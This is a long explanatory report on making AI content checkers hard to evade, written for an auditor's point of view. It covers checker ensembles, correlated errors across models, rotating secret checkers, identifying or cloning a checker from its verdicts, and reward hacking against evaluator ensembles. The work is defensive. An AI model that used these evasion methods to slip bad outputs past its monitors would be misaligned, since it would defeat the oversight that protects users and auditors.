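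### Three ways to combine verdicts

Suppose the bank's auditor runs three checkers, each with a threshold of 0.5, and a reply scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. A rule that flags a reply when any checker does would flag this one because of the 0.9. A majority rule would pass it, because two of the three scores are below the threshold. A rule based on the average score would flag it, since the average is 0.53, but would pass it if the highest score were 0.7.

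The any-flag rule is the hardest to evade. Suppose each of three private checkers passes 35% of adversarial outputs, the success rate of a single surrogate against a retrained copy of Gmail's file classifier. If the checkers' errors are independent, all three pass only 0.35³ = 4.3% of outputs. Under the majority rule, an output needs only two passes, and 28% of outputs get them. The rate for the average rule can't be calculated from the 35% alone, because it also depends on how far each score is from the threshold.

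The any-flag rule also produces more false alarms. Five checkers with independent false-positive rates of 1% would together wrongly flag 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of acceptable replies. That is 44 of the bank's 900 acceptable replies, compared with 9 for a single checker. Requiring a majority of the five to flag a reply would lower the rate to about one in 100,000. The auditor could instead keep the any-flag rule and bring its rate back to 1% by raising each checker's threshold until its false-positive rate is 0.2%, but each checker would then miss more bad replies.

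### How correlation changes the gain

If the three checkers are identical, they all pass the same 35% of adversarial outputs, and the ensemble is no better than one of them. Real checkers fall somewhere between identical and independent. For two checkers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the bad outputs, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both miss as

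p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' errors. If each checker misses 35%, both miss the same 12% when ρ is 0, 24% when ρ is 0.5, and 35% when ρ is 1.

With three or more checkers, the correlation between pairs is no longer enough to determine their combined error rates. The table below uses the simplest assumption, that three checkers always agree on a share ρ of the outputs and judge the rest independently. Each passes 35% of adversarial outputs and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones.

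| Correlation | Adversarial outputs passed, any-flag rule | Adversarial outputs passed, majority rule | Acceptable outputs flagged, any-flag rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 28.2% | 3.0% |
| 0.25 | 12.0% | 29.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.6% | 31.6% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 1% |

When L = G/4, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%. One secret checker that misses 35% of attempts is therefore too weak to deter a developer. Three such checkers under the any-flag rule would be enough, as long as their correlation is no higher than about 0.5.

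Correlation matters even more when the checkers are good. If each misses 1 adversarial output in 100, three independent checkers would all miss the same output only 1 time in a million. With a correlation of 0.1, they would all miss it about 1 time in 1,000. A developer testing rewordings on private copies would then need about a thousand tries instead of a million.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

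*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public set of results, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

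On the larger set, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An auditor who buys access to models from two companies may therefore get two checkers that make nearly the same errors.

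Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For example, two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree 82% of the time by chance (81% both right and 1% both wrong). If they agree 91% of the time, κ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. CAPA also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option.

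Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and found that models from different developers were more similar in the more accurate groups. They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models, and every judge tended to give higher scores to models that resembled it. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of this arose because accurate models resemble good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A checker from another company therefore isn't necessarily impartial.

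Models' errors also overlap outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answer 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't carry over directly to an audit. A checker has only two verdicts, so two checkers that both misjudge a reply always make the same mistake. The auditor needs to know whether their mistakes fall on the same replies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that k correlated ones are worth:

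effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges, this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that figure above 1/φ, about 2.6. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote. On two other datasets, the majority vote did 2.5 and 6.5 points worse than the best judge. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

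A majority vote can discard a correct minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly and the best single model 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of the correct minority answers were probably lucky guesses, but they still suggest that an any-flag rule, which rejects a reply if even one checker flags it, could catch many bad replies that a majority would pass. The rule would also raise more false alarms, because a single mistaken flag is enough to trigger it.

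### How attacks transfer between deepfake detectors

Shared errors on ordinary questions don't show how often an output prepared against one checker will fool another. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how often this happens with detectors of deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered pictures of people. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. They used two attacks to make small changes to 2,000 deepfakes to fool each detector in turn, and tested the altered images on the other 59, which gave 3,540 pairings per attack.

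Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time against the detector used to create them. Against other detectors, the first attack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average. The second, designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise, succeeded 19.5% of the time. The researchers estimated how much higher the success rate was when two detectors shared a property, holding their other measured properties fixed.

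| What the two detectors share | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | +22.3 points | +13.5 points |
| Kind of pretraining | +9.4 points | +21.3 points |
| Training images | +3.2 points | +19.0 points |
| Broad type of design only | +3.7 points | +7.1 points |

The second attack succeeded about 30% of the time between detectors with the same kind of pretraining, and 6% to 12% of the time between detectors with different kinds. As in the brain-signal study, many weaknesses inherited from pretraining evidently survived task-specific training, so several private checkers fine-tuned from one parent model would probably share them.

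The low averages understate what a persistent attacker could do. Mamede and colleagues also tried both attacks with every other detector as a surrogate, then counted how many images had at least one version that fooled the target. The average was 96%, and it was still 64% when they excluded every surrogate that had the target's exact design or its full set of training images. They concluded that keeping the model and its data secret is not enough against attackers who can probe the target.

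The 64% is an upper limit, because each image in that test had 60 or 80 altered versions and an attacker would have to find out which of them worked. A developer who gets one attempt and no feedback would do closer to the 7% or 20% average. The test also allowed surrogates with the same kind of pretraining as the target, so a detector built from an unusual parent model might be harder to fool. The detectors were not especially good, averaging an AUROC of 0.75 on a mixture of deepfakes. The gap between 20% and 64% is a reason for an auditor to limit how many verdicts the developer can see, even if every member of the ensemble is secret.

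### Which differences between checkers help

The deepfake results favour members with different parents, but for language models a different parent may not be enough. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true. They read each verdict with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal features as input. Errors correlated at 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. But pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, it raised the share from 8.4% to 8.9%.

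In these tests, correlation accounted for only about half of the errors that two checkers shared. The other half was the overlap expected by chance, which is p₁p₂ in the formula for two checkers. If a checker from another family is also less accurate, the larger p₁p₂ can cancel the benefit of the lower correlation. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, far more variation than family could explain, so an auditor should compare candidate pairs by the false claims that both models accept.

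That normally requires labelled replies, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to do part of it without them. The auditor asks each checker about a statement and its opposite, such as "this reply recommends a fund" and "this reply does not recommend a fund". If both checkers accept both statements, they must share an error, whichever statement is true. After the researchers corrected for models' tendency to answer yes, this test found 30% to 78% of the shared errors on three datasets. It can't detect cases in which both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one, and a reply prepared to fool them might well have that effect.

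Different training data helped in the deepfake study, where each set contained different kinds of manipulation. Splitting data from a single source seems to help much less. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes in a pair on separate halves of the same data, the correlation fell by 0.04 for one kind of probe and not at all for the other, and the amount of shared error didn't change.

Checkers can also differ in the type of evidence they use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined a probe that reads the internal features of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with a separate classifier that reads the conversation. On about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain dangerous information, averaging these two stopped more attacks than averaging two text classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the text classifier's, although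 both were trained on the same kind of data. The researchers chose the best weights for each average on the test data, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would in use.

Combining checkers seems to help when they read different types of evidence, as they did in Cunningham and colleagues' study. Gorbett and colleagues seem to disagree, since they found that errors were at least as correlated between two probes as between two text verdicts, but each of their pairs read only one type of evidence. The style detector that survived tuning against word-probability detectors also fits this pattern. An auditor may find a probe hard to arrange, though, because the developer would have to provide access to the audited system's internal features.

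An auditor who can't get that access could choose members by how differently they write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair of models' replies compressed together, since replies that share many patterns compress well. After correcting for length and for how often each character appeared, pairs whose replies had less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, though the link was modest (average correlation −0.22). Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other equally capable groups. Choosing models whose replies differed in meaning didn't help. The method needs no labelled replies, but Tieman and Markou did not test it against anyone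 trying to cause errors.

### Optimising against the whole ensemble

An any-flag ensemble is mathematically a single checker whose score is the highest of its members' scores:

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ)

A developer with all the weights can try to lower the checkers' combined score, S, as it would a single checker's score. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) reports such an attack on three detectors of altered images. Fooling an image classifier with no detectors took an average change of 0.11 on the paper's scale. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18, still too small for a person to notice.

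One of the three detectors added little to the other two, because images made to fool either of those also fooled it more than 90% of the time. Images made to fool that detector worked on the other two only about 20% of the time.

Training a system against an ensemble has a similar result. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied ensembles of five reward models. One test used the scores to pick the best of many summaries. The picks beat the original system's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble fine-tuned from one parent, and 90% with an ensemble fine-tuned from separate parents. The parents differed only in the randomness of their pretraining. Averaging the scores usually worked about as well as any other rule. Using the lowest score, which is equivalent to flagging if any checker flags, was generally worse at improving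 quality.

Even the ensembles with separate parents shared errors, and training exploited them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half. Lists made up about 8% of both the answers people had preferred and those they had rejected, yet the reward models had all come to favour them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Averaging n reward models shrinks the effect of independent errors in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the models share, however many there are.

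Newer models from different makers have not solved the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model to solve school mathematics problems. Four models from different families evaluated each answer, and the reward was their average confidence that it was correct. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned patterns of argument that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. One of the four evaluators was the model in training, and all four were small, so stronger evaluators might have delayed the collapse.

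Rentschler and Roberts also tried a single evaluator that saw the correct answers to some of the problems. Showing it the answers to just 1% of them prevented the collapse, with only a slight loss of accuracy. An honest developer who wants to avoid drifting towards a checker's mistakes may therefore gain more from a few expert-labelled replies than from several extra checkers. This does not protect against a developer who wants the mistakes, because the developer decides what goes into the training.

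### Public and secret members

If every checker in the ensemble is public and the developer knows the policy and the combining rule, it can test replies on the whole ensemble and submit only those that pass. If some checkers are secret, it can still make sure a reply passes the public ones, but it can't test the reply on the secret ones. The next table gives the chance of success under the any-flag rule for three checkers that each pass 35% of adversarial outputs, using the same simple model of correlation as before.

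| Members | Errors independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three secret | 4.3% | 20% |
| One public, two secret | 12% | 56% |
| Two public, one secret | 35% | 83% |
| Three public | 100% | 100% |

If the checkers' errors are independent, the public checkers add no protection once the developer has prepared for them, and only the secret ones can still catch a bad reply. If the errors are correlated, the public checkers also help the developer find blind spots that the secret ones share. A reply that passes two public checkers then has an 83% chance of passing the third, secret one, compared with 35% for a reply prepared without them. At L = 4G, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of passing is above 80%, so an ensemble with one secret checker would no longer deter the developer.

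Leaving the public checkers out of the ensemble wouldn't remove this risk, because the developer can use any public model as a surrogate, or train many surrogates of its own, as the attackers in the Gmail tests did. Public checkers still help catch accidental violations, and outsiders can rerun them to check their verdicts. The auditor should test the secret checkers on bad replies that every public checker passes, to find out how much the secret ones add.

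## Does rotating secret checkers help?

An auditor can keep a pool of checkers and secretly pick one for each audit. The developer of the audited system then doesn't know which checker will judge the system's replies, even if it has copies of them all. How much this helps depends on how often a reply prepared for one checker also passes the others. The protection also weakens as the developer sees more verdicts.

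### The value of a secret draw

Suppose the pool has m checkers, all equally likely to be in use, and the developer prepares a reply for one of them. Let s be the chance that the reply passes that checker, and t the chance that it passes any other, which is the rate of transfer. The developer picks the right checker one time in m, so the evasion rate is

e = (s + (m − 1)t)/m = t + (s − t)/m

The table uses s = 90% and t = 35%, roughly the success rates of Nasr and colleagues against Gmail's file classifier when they had its weights and when they had only one surrogate.

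| Checkers in the pool | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 40.5% |
| 100 | 35.6% |

Adding a second checker lowers the evasion rate by 27.5 points, but going from 10 checkers to 100 lowers it by only 5 points. No pool can get below 35%, because a reply prepared for the wrong checker still passes that often. Making the checkers less alike therefore helps more than adding many similar ones. If such replies passed only 17.5% of the time, a pool of five would have an evasion rate of 32%, lower than a pool of any size can reach when they pass 35% of the time.

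As before, the developer gains on average from an attempt when e is above L/(G + L). Two checkers are enough to deter the developer when L = 4G, and four are enough when L = G. When L is half of G, the threshold is 33%, and no pool of checkers is large enough to deter the developer.

On these figures, a single private checker that has never leaked would also have an evasion rate of about 35%. Drawing from a pool of public checkers can approach that level of protection but not exceed it. Drawing from a pool of private checkers helps only once the developer has obtained or copied some of them.

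The developer can also prepare for several checkers at once. If a reply prepared for three of ten checkers passes those three 90% of the time and the other seven 50% of the time, the evasion rate is (3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.5)/10 = 62%, compared with 40.5% for a reply prepared for one. A developer with all ten checkers can search for a reply that passes every one of them, and such a reply will pass whichever checker is drawn. These replies are rarer, but the developer can easily test many candidates in private. In the Gmail tests, attackers with enough surrogates got back to about 90%, so this kind of preparation can undo almost all the benefit of rotation. A good pool therefore needs private checkers whose errors are weakly correlated.

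If the developer needs many replies to pass, the audit is much harder to pass when the auditor draws a new checker for each reply instead of one for the whole audit. Suppose the developer needs 20 replies to pass, the pool has five checkers, and each reply's result is independent once the checker is fixed. With one checker for the whole audit, all 20 pass about 2.4% of the time, nearly always because the developer guessed the right checker. With a new draw for each reply, all 20 pass less than one time in a million. But the auditor should not draw again when the developer resubmits the same reply, because a second try would raise that reply's chance of passing from 46% to about 67%.

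### What a defender loses by revealing its choice

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures the value of secrecy in a simpler game. A defender runs either an ordinary image classifier or a hardened one, trained or modified to resist adversarial examples. The attacker can't inspect the classifier, so it prepares its images on a surrogate classifier, which can also be ordinary or hardened.

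The researchers ran nine attacks on 181 models, using two sets of images. On average, attacks did better when the surrogate was the same kind of model as the target. On small images, one attack raised the error rate of hardened classifiers by 3.4 percentage points with an ordinary surrogate and by 17.2 points with a hardened one. An auditor who tests a hardened checker using only ordinary surrogates could therefore badly underestimate how well attacks transfer to it.

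For the same attack on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the classifiers got these shares of the images wrong:

| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who reveals its choice should use the hardened classifier. The attacker will then use a hardened surrogate, and the error rate will be 36.41%, compared with 58.16% if the defender revealed an ordinary classifier.

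A defender who hides its choice can mix the two. Let q be the probability that it uses the hardened classifier. The attacker expects an error rate of

58.16(1 − q) + 30.01q with an ordinary surrogate, and

34.84(1 − q) + 36.41q with a hardened one.

The two error rates are equal, at 36.07%, when q = 23.32/29.72, or about 78.5%. At any other value of q, an attacker could cause more errors by using one of the surrogates. So the defender does best by using the weaker classifier about one time in five, which lowers the error rate by 0.34 points. Most of the errors would occur without an attack, since the hardened classifiers got 28% of unaltered images wrong.

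Revealing the choice hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image set, by at most 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose the best of the nine attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on the small images.

These losses are small partly because the attacker learned only whether the classifier was hardened and still had to work with surrogates. Publishing the weights would have given it an exact copy. Hardening was also nearly always the better choice, so the defender had little to gain from mixing. Revealing which of two equally good checkers is in use raises the evasion rate from 62.5% to 90% under the Gmail figures, a loss of 27.5 points.

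In the game, a defender who revealed anything also had to commit to one kind of classifier. A defender who published its odds and hid only the outcome of the draw would still hold the attacker to 36.07%, because the calculation already assumes the attacker knows the odds. An auditor can likewise publish the size of its pool and the odds of each draw without weakening the rotation.

### A changing pool in a simulated power grid

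Rotating checkers is an example of what security engineers call moving target defence, which means repeatedly changing a system so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) applies it to neural networks that detect false meter readings. An attacker can use false readings to mislead an operator about the state of the power grid, and can adjust them to get past a detector whose weights it knows.

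The researchers made ten variants of one detector by randomly changing its weights and retraining each variant on different data. They also gave some variants adversarial training. The ten variants vote on each set of readings, and the operator replaces the whole pool at regular intervals.

In simulations of a small standard grid, four defences that relied on a single fixed detector caught none of the attacks adapted to them. The pool caught 94.2%. It took 3,832 seconds to build, and adversarial training for six of its ten variants took up nearly three quarters of that time. Combining a pool with small changes to the electrical properties of some power lines caught more than 99% of the attacks and needed adversarial training for only one variant. This defence took 1,551 seconds to build, and the line changes raised the grid's operating cost by 0.1%.

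The comparison between 0% and 94.2% overstates the value of rotation because the attacker had full knowledge of each fixed defence but knew only the original detector when attacking the pool. Chen and colleagues also had all ten variants vote instead of drawing one at random, so their pool is closer to a private ensemble made from one public parent. They did not simulate an attacker who learns about the pool over time, so the results don't show how often to replace the pool.

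The changes to the power lines may be more useful to an auditor than the pool, because they made the attacker's knowledge of the grid out of date as well as its knowledge of the detector. The bank's auditor could similarly change the customer questions it uses to test the assistant, so that replies the developer prepared for the old questions would no longer fit.

### How verdicts give the checker away

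Statisticians face a similar problem with a holdout set, which is data they set aside to test a model. If they adjust the model after each test, it gradually fits the holdout set rather than the patterns that hold in new data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with labels set by coin flip, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst who used the same holdout set to choose the model's inputs and test the result would have reported an accuracy of over 63%. Even an honest developer who fixes whatever the auditor flags could fit its system to a checker in this way.

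They also proved a limit on the damage. Suppose that someone who has seen no answers has at most a probability β of achieving some outcome. After k yes-or-no answers, the probability is at most

2ᵏ · β

The reason is that k answers can form only 2ᵏ different patterns. Someone with a separate plan for each pattern has a chance of success no greater than the sum of the plans' chances. Each plan's chance is at most β, so the total is at most 2ᵏβ.

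For rotation, the outcome is that the audited system identifies which of ten checkers is in use. Its chance of doing so is 1 in 10 before it receives any verdicts, and each verdict can at most double that chance. The last column again uses the 90% and 35% figures.

| Verdicts seen | Highest chance of identifying the checker | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 46% |
| 2 | 40% | 57% |
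| 3 | 80% | 79% |
| 4 | 100% | 90% |

At L = 4G, the rotation could stop deterring the developer after four verdicts in the worst case, where the developer has all ten checkers and each verdict rules out as many of them as possible. A verdict on a reply that every checker would flag doesn't help the developer identify the one in use. But an audit can produce thousands of verdicts, including some on replies that the checkers would disagree about. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) found that outsiders could work out which of four candidate guard models an AI system was using, though it describes identifying a proprietary one as a harder problem.

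A developer who doesn't have the checkers can train copies of them on their verdicts. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, measured how fast such copies improve. In one test, the original was a linear classifier that predicted people's income from 68 features. The table shows how often a copy disagreed with the original after learning from different numbers of verdicts. In the last column, each verdict came with the closest example that would have received the opposite verdict.

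| Verdicts | Disagreement, verdicts only | Disagreement, with closest opposite example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.2% | 12.4% |
| 50 | 19.2% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.006% |

A language model's verdicts are much harder to imitate than a linear classifier's, so a developer would probably need more of them. But the developer could start from the checker's public parent and would only have to learn what the private training changed. Even a copy that usually agrees with the checker on ordinary replies may disagree on the unusual ones a developer would want to use.

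The last column shows how detailed feedback can make a classifier easier to copy. On two text-classification tasks, adding the closest example with the opposite verdict cut the number of verdicts needed for a good copy by a factor of 200. An auditor gives away similar information by showing the developer the smallest edit that would turn a flag into a pass.

Marking replies as borderline can also help a developer who is trying to copy the checker, because it shows where the threshold is. But withholding verdicts on borderline replies can stop a developer who already knows the checker and wants to confirm that a reply narrowly passes. In Gaikwad's simulation, this blocked every attempt, but it also meant withholding verdicts on about nine inputs in ten, which few auditors could accept. An auditor can avoid the conflict by having people judge the borderline replies and reporting only the final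 verdict, so that the developer can't tell which replies were close.

In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the guardrails (safety filters) of the commercial chatbots ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 from the chatbots' responses. They report that the copies matched the originals' rules more than 92% of the time and cost less than $85 in API fees.

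The 92% comes from multiple-choice questions about values, not from comparing verdicts on the same text. The copies correctly told harmful prompts from harmless ones 84% to 90% of the time. They were also weaker than the originals. On a set of jailbreak prompts, a separate safety model gave ChatGPT's responses an average harm score of 0.03 and the copy's responses 0.20. Because outsiders see only the finished response, the researchers may have copied the chatbot's own habits along with its filter. Yao and colleagues suggest changing the guardrails over time as one countermeasure, but they didn't test this.

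Copying a model from its answers is also an ordinary engineering technique. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained small probes to imitate Meta's Llama Guard 3, a public checker, by reading the internal features of the model that wrote the text. A developer can always read its own system's internal features, so it could try to train similar probes on an auditor's verdicts.

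### Releasing less, and releasing it later

The limit that Dwork and colleagues proved depends on how many different reports the auditor could issue, so the auditor can leak less by issuing simpler reports. The table gives the most, in bits, that a report on 1,000 replies could reveal (one bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer).

| What the auditor releases | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
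| A verdict on every reply | 1,000 bits |
| A list of flagged replies, if there are never more than five | 43 bits |
| The number of flags | 10 bits |
| Whether the number of flags exceeds a limit | 1 bit |

The second row shows why a system that passes nearly every check learns little about its checker, since most of the information comes from the few flags. Dwork and colleagues used this idea to design a method for reusing a holdout set, which stops answering after a fixed number of failures. An auditor could similarly retire a checker after a set number of flags rather than a set number of months.

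Identifying one of ten checkers takes less than four bits, so even a count of flags could in theory reveal which one was used. In practice, the count depends mostly on how many replies broke the rule, and the developer would have to know that number precisely to learn much about the checker. The auditor can make the count even less informative by adding a little random noise. In the coin-flip experiment, a method that combined noise with very limited answers kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%.

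An auditor that has to release scores can alter them slightly. *ADS-C* (2026) changed the probabilities that an image classifier returned without changing its top answer. Copies trained on the altered probabilities agreed with the original on 52% of images instead of 83% in a test with 10 categories, and on 31% instead of 49% in a test with 100 categories. A report with only "pass" or "flag" has no scores to alter, so an auditor that doesn't need to release scores should withhold them.

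The auditor can also hold back all verdicts until it has retired the checker, so the developer can't use them against that checker. The verdicts may still help against the next checker if the two have the same parent model or training data, so the auditor should change those too. Retired checkers also shouldn't return to the pool. If the auditor kept drawing from the same ten and released 1,000 verdicts from each, the developer would eventually have enough to start copying all of them.

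But the developer needs to know about violations to fix them, and while the auditor waits, the bank's assistant may go on giving customers investment advice. The auditor could report serious violations as soon as an expert confirms them, and mix in others that experts found in random samples. The developer would then know that a reply broke the rule, but not whether the checker had caught it.

### Checking old replies with new checkers

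The auditor can also store the system's replies and run later checkers on them. The developer can't have tested those replies against a checker that didn't exist when the system wrote them. Similarly, statisticians can use a fresh holdout set for each new round of analysis, which is reliable because nobody has had a chance to adapt to it. Dwork and colleagues describe this as the only approach previously known to be safe. Their work concerns data analysis, so it supports re-checking only by analogy.

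Suppose a bad reply has a 90% chance of passing the original checker and a 35% chance of passing each later one, and the checkers' errors are independent.

| Later checks | Chance that the reply passes every check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 31.5% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 3.9% |

Two later checks would deter a developer even at L = G/4, where the threshold is 20%. On the same figures, no pool of secret checkers could deter the developer. If the later checkers shared half their errors, in the simple model used for ensembles, the chance of evasion with three later checks would be about 18% instead of 3.9%, so three would be just enough.

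Later checkers may also be better. If open-weight models keep improving, an auditor who re-checks replies after a year will have stronger public models than any the developer could have practised on.

Late detection deters a developer only if the penalty still matters when it comes. If the contract has ended by then, or the company has replaced the system and kept the profits, L may be close to zero. The auditor could therefore have the developer agree in advance to repay fees or publish a correction if a later check finds deliberate evasion. Re-checking also comes too late for customers who have already acted on bad advice, though the bank can contact them.

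Each new checker also adds false alarms, as it would in an any-flag ensemble. At a false-positive rate of 2%, four checks with independent errors would wrongly flag about 70 of the bank's 900 acceptable replies, and experts would have to read every flagged reply. The auditor also has to store customers' financial conversations securely for years. It needs to keep the version of the policy in force at the time as well, because a later checker using a newer version might flag replies that broke no rule when the assistant wrote them.

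### What rotation costs

Training another checker usually costs less than measuring how often it is wrong. To measure that, the bank's auditor needs replies that experts have already judged. If a checker misses 20 of 200 bad replies, its measured evasion rate is 10%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 14%. The auditor can use the same 200 replies for every checker in the pool. But if it also uses them to decide which checkers to keep, the measured evasion rates will be too low, as happens with any reused holdout set. The auditor will therefore need new expert-judged replies from time to time, and it must keep the test replies as secret as the weights.

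Changing checkers also makes results from different periods harder to compare. Suppose the old checker misses 10% of bad replies and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones, while the new one misses 20% and wrongly flags 1%. If 100 of the assistant's 1,000 replies break the rule in each period, the old checker raises 108 flags and the new one 89. The number of flags falls by about 18%, which looks like an improvement even though the assistant's behavior hasn't changed.

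The auditor can correct for this if it knows both error rates. Let F be the number of flags, n the number of replies, e the evasion rate and f the false-positive rate. The estimated number of bad replies is

(F − n·f)/(1 − e − f)

This gives (108 − 20)/0.88 = 100 for the old checker and (89 − 10)/0.79 = 100 for the new one. The correction works only if e is accurate for the replies in the audit. If the developer has prepared its replies to evade the checker, e will be higher than the value the auditor measured on ordinary replies, and the estimate will be too low. Running the new checker on stored replies from the previous period gives a more direct comparison, because the same checker then checks both sets.

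Rotation also creates more secrets and more people who could leak them. If five people have access to the checkers and each has a 2% chance of leaking one in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10%. With 20 people, it is about 33%. The auditor can reduce the risk by giving each person access to only one checker and having a computer draw the checkers.

Replacing the checkers regularly limits the damage from a leak. If the auditor replaces them every three months, a leaked checker stays useful to the developer for about six weeks on average. A leak of the training data and method would do damage for longer, because the developer could use them to make its own versions of future checkers. The auditor would then have to change how it trains its checkers.

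## What is lost when the checker is secret, and can it still be inspected?

A secret checker is harder to evade, but outsiders can't look for its flaws, rerun its verdicts or find out whether it is biased towards the company that made it. An auditor can restore some of this scrutiny, for example by proving that it never swapped one secret checker for another, or by letting an independent inspector test the weights. Someone still has to vouch for the checker's quality, and few of these arrangements have a track record with working checkers.

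### What outsiders can do with a public checker

Much of the evidence on checkers' weaknesses comes from outsiders who tested public models. Young, for example, could try new prompts on ten guard models because anyone can run those models. An auditor with a secret checker has to think of such tests without outsiders' help.

A developer can contest a flag without seeing the weights, by asking an expert whether the reply broke the rule. A wrong pass is harder to challenge without them. Suppose the checker passes a reply in which the assistant recommends a fund, and a customer of the bank loses money on it. If the checker is public, the customer's lawyer or a journalist can test it on similar replies and learn whether it missed one odd case or misses all formal-sounding advice. If it is secret, only the auditor can investigate, and the auditor may not want to publish an embarrassing result.

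Testing a checker for favouritism takes many verdicts. Suppose a checker misses 20 of 200 bad replies (10%) from its maker's system and 10 of 200 (5%) from a rival's. If the checker treated both systems alike, a gap that large would still arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time. The same rates in 1,000 bad replies from each system would be convincing. Anyone with enough expert-judged replies can run this test on a public checker, but testing a secret one requires the auditor's cooperation.

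### The dispute over gpt-oss-safeguard

A week after OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, Nolan reported in *Fortune* that experts disagreed about publishing it (*OpenAI's new safety tools*, 2025). David Krueger, a professor at the research institute Mila, said the release would help attackers as well as defenders, because it made ways past these classifiers and similar safeguards easier to develop. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term harm but thought sharing how defences work eventually produces ones that are hard to get past.

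Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers succeed anyway. His group had accidentally found a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He therefore thought it useful to publish tools that stop less determined people.

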